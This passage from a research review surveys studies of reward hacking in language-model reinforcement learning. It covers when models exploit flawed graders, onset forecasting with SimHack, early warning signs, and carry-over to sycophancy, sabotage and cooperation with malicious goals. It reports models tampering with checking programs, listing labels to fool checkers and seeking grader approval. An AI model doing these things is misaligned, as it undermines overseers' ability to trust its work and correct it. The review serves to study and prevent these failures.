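These results also don't establish a safe level of exposure, although the first pattern to be exploited always had at least 1.92 expected rewards per step. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a company's report on its own experiments, describes training a model with 1 billion weights to write stories about an ancient forest, with a hidden bonus for using a particular word. The word "midnight" appeared in 1.56% of stories before training and in half of them after 18 steps. "Tuesday" started at 0.16%, or about one story in every five batches of 128. The lower starting rate delayed the exploit, but the word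 still appeared in 47.7% of stories after 100 steps.

### Why exploitation appeared only on hard problems

Lyu and colleagues trained on two sets of problems: hard ones, which the original policy solved in one or two of eight attempts, and easy ones, which it solved in five to seven. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard set but not on the easy one, and the reverse never happened.

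GRPO's normalization helps to explain this. In a group of eight responses, if the judge accepts a share q, each accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q) / (8q)).

In a group of eight responses, the normalized advantage of an accepted response is about 2.5 when the judge accepts only that one and 0.54 when it accepts six. On hard problems, an exploit may be the only response in its group to earn a reward, in which case training reinforces it strongly.

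Lyu and colleagues estimate that an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard problems as on easy ones. This difference alone can't account for the result, because some patterns on easy problems had exposures of up to 9.4 without being exploited. Dividing 9.4 by 2.6 to adjust for the difference gives 3.6, still well above 1.92.

The missing part is what happens when the judge rejects the exploit. A rejected response has an advantage of about −0.35 in the first kind of group and −1.6 in the second. If the judge accepts a pattern 61% of the time, its average advantage is

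- hard: 0.61 × 2.5 − 0.39 × 0.35 ≈ 1.4
- easy: 0.61 × 0.54 − 0.39 × 1.6 ≈ −0.3

So training reinforces the pattern on hard problems and discourages it on easy ones. A score that includes this effect separated exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure, with an AUROC of 0.993. (The two sets also drew on different sources of problems, so difficulty may not be the only cause.)

In other settings, easy tasks can encourage exploits too. Prime Intellect trained its model to write short texts that met several checkable requirements, again with a hidden bonus for one word:

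| Reward for the stated task | Steps until half of the responses had the word |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to earn | 38 |
| Always earned in full | 47 |
| Average of all the requirements | 58 |
| Average of seven requirements | 77 |

The two findings are compatible because the two setups rewarded exploits differently. Prime Intellect added the bonus to the reward for the task, so when every response did the task perfectly, only the bonus made their rewards differ. In the mathematics experiments, an exploit could earn only the same reward as a correct answer, so it gave little advantage when correct answers were common. The differences in the table are modest and seem to come from single runs.

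Finished models also tend to exploit graders more often when tasks are harder. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explains which ones travel east. Some models listed the eastbound trains instead, which satisfied a checker that tested only the labels. Across all the models, this happened 40 times on the ten easier levels and 458 times on the ten harder ones. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), most models cheated more often at three puzzle games as the games got harder. Neither result shows whether the models exploited the grader because the intended structure was hard to find or because reward was hard to earn honestly.

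Helff and colleagues also trained two identical models with different checkers. One checker looked only at the labels, and the other also renamed the trains and tested whether the rule still worked. Only the model trained with the first checker learned to list trains.

### Comparing training recipes

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) try to predict when exploits will take over a training run. They define *onset* as the first step at which at least half of the policy's responses are exploits. The forecast depends on the whole training recipe, including the starting policy, prompt order and settings such as the learning rate. Their dataset covers 325 runs with 33 recipes, in which small Qwen3 models solved programming problems under graders with a known flaw.

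Repeating the training to test each recipe would be expensive, so SimHack simulates it. For every prompt, it keeps a probability for each of three types of response: correct, exploit and other. At each step, it draws some responses at random and updates the probabilities. In simplified form, the new probabilities are proportional to

αS + β,

where S holds the current probabilities. The factor α strengthens or weakens tendencies the policy already has, and β adds new ones. Both depend on the responses just drawn, including those to other prompts, so an exploit that earns a reward on one problem can spread to the rest. The researchers fit these effects to a few real runs and then simulate other recipes many times.

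In the main test, SimHack was fitted to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-weight model and used to predict the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-weight model. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Estimating the onset from five real runs of each recipe did worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because onset varies so much between runs. One of the eight recipes had zero error under both methods, probably because none of its runs reached onset and all were assigned the final step as their onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error would be 12.9%.

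Deng and colleagues also found that the initial rate of exploits doesn't determine the onset, since some policies that produced more exploits before training took longer to reach it. This is compatible with the exposure results because the two studies make different comparisons. Lyu and colleagues rank flaws within a single run, where the learning rate, prompts and number of responses are the same for every pattern and so don't affect the ranking. These differ between recipes, so a policy with many exploits may still take longer to reach onset if its learning rate is lower. Higher exposure didn't guarantee exploitation in Lyu and colleagues' data either, where an exposure of 9.4 on easy problems led to none but 1.92 on hard problems was enough. The initial rate also differs from exposure because it includes failed attempts to fool the grader in one of Deng and colleagues' two environments.

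SimHack can help a developer choose a safer training recipe. Deng and colleagues used it to select four ways of ordering the prompts, then tested them in real runs. On average, exploitation began 96.6% later than with four simpler orderings, although one of those put the most exploit-prone prompts first, which makes a delay easier to achieve. Exploitation began relatively early when easy problems came first, perhaps because this left the hard problems until the end, and correct answers to those compete little with the exploit.

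SimHack doesn't predict which flaw a policy will exploit, because it puts all exploits into one category. It also needs real runs in the same environment and a detector that recognises the exploits, so someone who doesn't yet know about the flaw couldn't use SimHack.

### Warning signs during training

A policy may learn how its grader works before it starts exploiting the grader's flaws. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for this knowledge in a 14-billion-parameter model trained on programming problems with an incomplete set of tests. At regular intervals, they showed the model the same programs, which passed the incomplete tests but failed the full ones. They asked it whether each program solved the task, whether the grader would accept the program, and what flaw would let it through. Two other language models scored each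 answer from 0 to 5. The overall score is the share of programs for which all three answers got at least 4.

| What happened | Step |
|---|---|
| Judgements of correctness passed their threshold | 27 |
| Predictions about the grader passed theirs | 47 |
| Explanations of the flaw passed theirs | 103 |
| The overall score passed 0.35 | 124 |
| At least 25% of responses were exploits, twice in a row | 164 |

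The overall score gave about 40 steps' warning, although this number depends on the two thresholds, and Beigi and colleagues call the 0.35 threshold descriptive. A comparison of 200 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) is better evidence. Checkpoints that had a high score but exploited the grader in fewer than 5% of responses were exploiting it in 37% on average twenty steps later. Checkpoints that had a low score but already exploited it in 15% to 30% of responses reached only 25%.

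A developer could use this method to stop a run early, but it doesn't support the premise that a designer can identify the substitute before training.

### What a model can detect and what it tends to produce

Extractability concerns a model's input, while propensity concerns its output, namely how often the model already behaves in a certain way.

Extractability could hardly matter in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, because the policy could exploit the judge by writing much the same thing for every problem, without detecting anything in the input. In Cruz and colleagues' experiments with film reviews, by contrast, GPT-2 could easily write positive or negative text but had to detect a feature of the prompt to produce the kind that would earn reward. The studies don't conflict, since each varied a different factor and left the other with little influence.

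For exploits that work on almost any prompt, such as writing longer answers for a grader with a length bias, propensity is probably the better predictor of what the policy will learn. A policy has vastly more possible responses than a classifier has labels, and training can't reward a response that the policy never tries. Extractability should matter again when an exploit earns reward only in some situations. If a grader rewards flattery only when the user has written a poem, the policy has to recognise the poem and also be inclined to flatter.

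*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that a model's propensities shape which exploit it learns. Models received an arithmetic puzzle and the program that checks the solution, and could earn the reward by solving the puzzle or by tampering with the puzzle or the program. With reinforcement learning alone, only two of eight models learned to tamper. The researchers then fine-tuned the other six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, about 1.2% of which contained tampering. During the reinforcement learning that followed, one of these models came to tamper in over 96% of its final answers, though Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever did.

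Fine-tuning also seems to have affected the type of exploit. The model that tampered in over 96% of its answers almost always disabled the check. A model that hadn't seen the fine-tuning examples always changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. But that model was also smaller, so fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the difference.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge an artificial preference for certain words, blessings, self-praise or a particular format, and trained a 4-billion-weight model on that judge's scores. In the first 60 steps, before any exploitation, they used an odds ratio to measure how strongly the preferred feature went with good answers (1 means no association). In the six runs with exploitation, it began earlier when the ratio was higher: between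 steps 68 and 116 when the ratio was at least 0.91, at step 301 when it was 0.86, and after step 450 when it was below 0.6. This is similar to predictivity in supervised learning, since training on the task itself reinforces a feature that often accompanies good work.

The other factor is whether the model can produce the feature reliably. When asked to use the preferred format, the model did so correctly in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. Once the model began to exploit the format, its use also grew more slowly than that of the other features. There were only six runs, but these measurements could help a designer who knows a judge's preferences predict which ones a model will exploit.

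None of these studies varies how easily a model can perceive the structure of its task. The closest is *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which trains models that accept images. On geometry problems, training with the real pictures raised a small model's accuracy by 23.8 percentage points. Training with a blank grey image in place of each picture still raised its accuracy on tests with the real pictures by 12.5 points. More than half of the improvement therefore didn't require learning from the pictures.

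They then built a task in which the answer depends on the picture, such as giving the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. Training raised a larger model's accuracy from 42.5% to 87.5%, while training on grey images gave essentially no gain. But when each training picture came with a caption that answered the question, the gain fell by nearly two thirds, even though the pictures and the reward were the same. The model learned much less about reading pictures because it could get the answer more easily from the caption.

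This supports the premise that reinforcement learning selects features the same way supervised learning does. Another possible explanation is that the caption lets the model answer every question correctly, so all the responses in a group earn the same reward and GRPO provides no training signal. The experiment also adds a shortcut instead of making the target feature harder to perceive, and it doesn't involve a flawed grader.

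A direct test would keep the grader and the policy's propensities fixed while presenting the same task in two encodings, such as a picture and a list of integers. The results on difficulty suggest that fewer responses would earn the reward honestly in the harder encoding, so exploits would have a larger advantage and take over sooner. Which exploit comes first would probably still depend on exposure. If so, perceptibility would help predict whether a language model will exploit its reward, but would be little help in predicting which exploit it will use.

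### When an exploit carries over to other tasks

A policy that writes the same worthless answer to every problem has learned an exploit, but it may not have a goal. One sign of a goal would be finding a new exploit when the old one stops working. Beigi and colleagues tested this by copying a model that exploited its grader in 40% of responses and repairing two of the grader's three flaws. After 60 more steps of training, the model exploited the remaining flaw in 49% to 61% of responses, depending on the flaw.

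Such a switch looks like pursuit of reward, but exposure predicts it even if the model has no goal. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one small policy's first exploit, it switched to the pattern with the next highest exposure. A similar objection applies to another result from Beigi and colleagues. Training with a correct grader reduced exploits from 40% of responses to 3%, but the model could still explain the flaws as well as before. When the faulty grader returned, exploits reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The model's knowledge of the flaws may have helped, but starting from 3% would have helped too.

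A better test is to change what a model believes about its grader without rewarding any behavior. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, did this with two copies of the same model. The researchers fine-tuned one copy on invented documents in which graders prefer one coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers another, and the second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed. If the first copy uses the first style in 80% of its programs and the second copy in 30%, the *grader gap* is 50 percentage points. A model that ignores its grader would have a gap of zero or below.

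In a training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, the grader gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning continued. The gaps between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed near zero. On honesty tests, a late checkpoint's behavior also depended much more on what it believed graders reward. In another test, training GPT-OSS-120B to exploit rewards raised its gap from 33 to 86 points.

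This result is closer to Ngo and colleagues' definition of a goal than any other here, because the models changed their behaviour according to what they expected to earn approval. It doesn't show whether they sought approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model can exploit a grader without such a goal, for example through a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests.

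Whether an exploit spreads to other tasks depends on the model and the training. According to *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), training a model to exploit coding rewards raised its rate of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training it on sycophancy raised its exploitation of coding rewards from 4.2% to 28.3%. But EleutherAI's report *Investigating reward hacking*, which covers about 750 coding problems, found that Qwen 3 models hardly carried exploits over from one problem to another, while GPT-OSS models carried them over much more readily.

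Some of the broader effects are worse than sycophancy. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes 2025 Anthropic experiments in which models that had learned to exploit coding rewards later cooperated with malicious goals and committed sabotage. A replication outside Anthropic, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, also found misaligned behaviour, but the amount depended on the setup. Models showed more of it when their written reasoning discussed the exploit than when it described solving the problem properly.

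The instructions a model receives during training can also keep it from using an exploit in other situations. Anthropic reports that a model trained on examples of cheating on software tests didn't learn to cheat unprompted if the training prompts had asked for cheating. A plausible explanation is that the model learned to cheat only on request. In reinforcement learning with a flawed grader, the prompts usually don't ask for the exploit, so nothing in them explains why it earns a reward.

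Developers can't yet rely on detecting these effects before release. In a 2026 assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as it later found. The company has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the permitted scope. It is also repairing or removing training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, but says reducing reward hacking gets harder as models become more capable.
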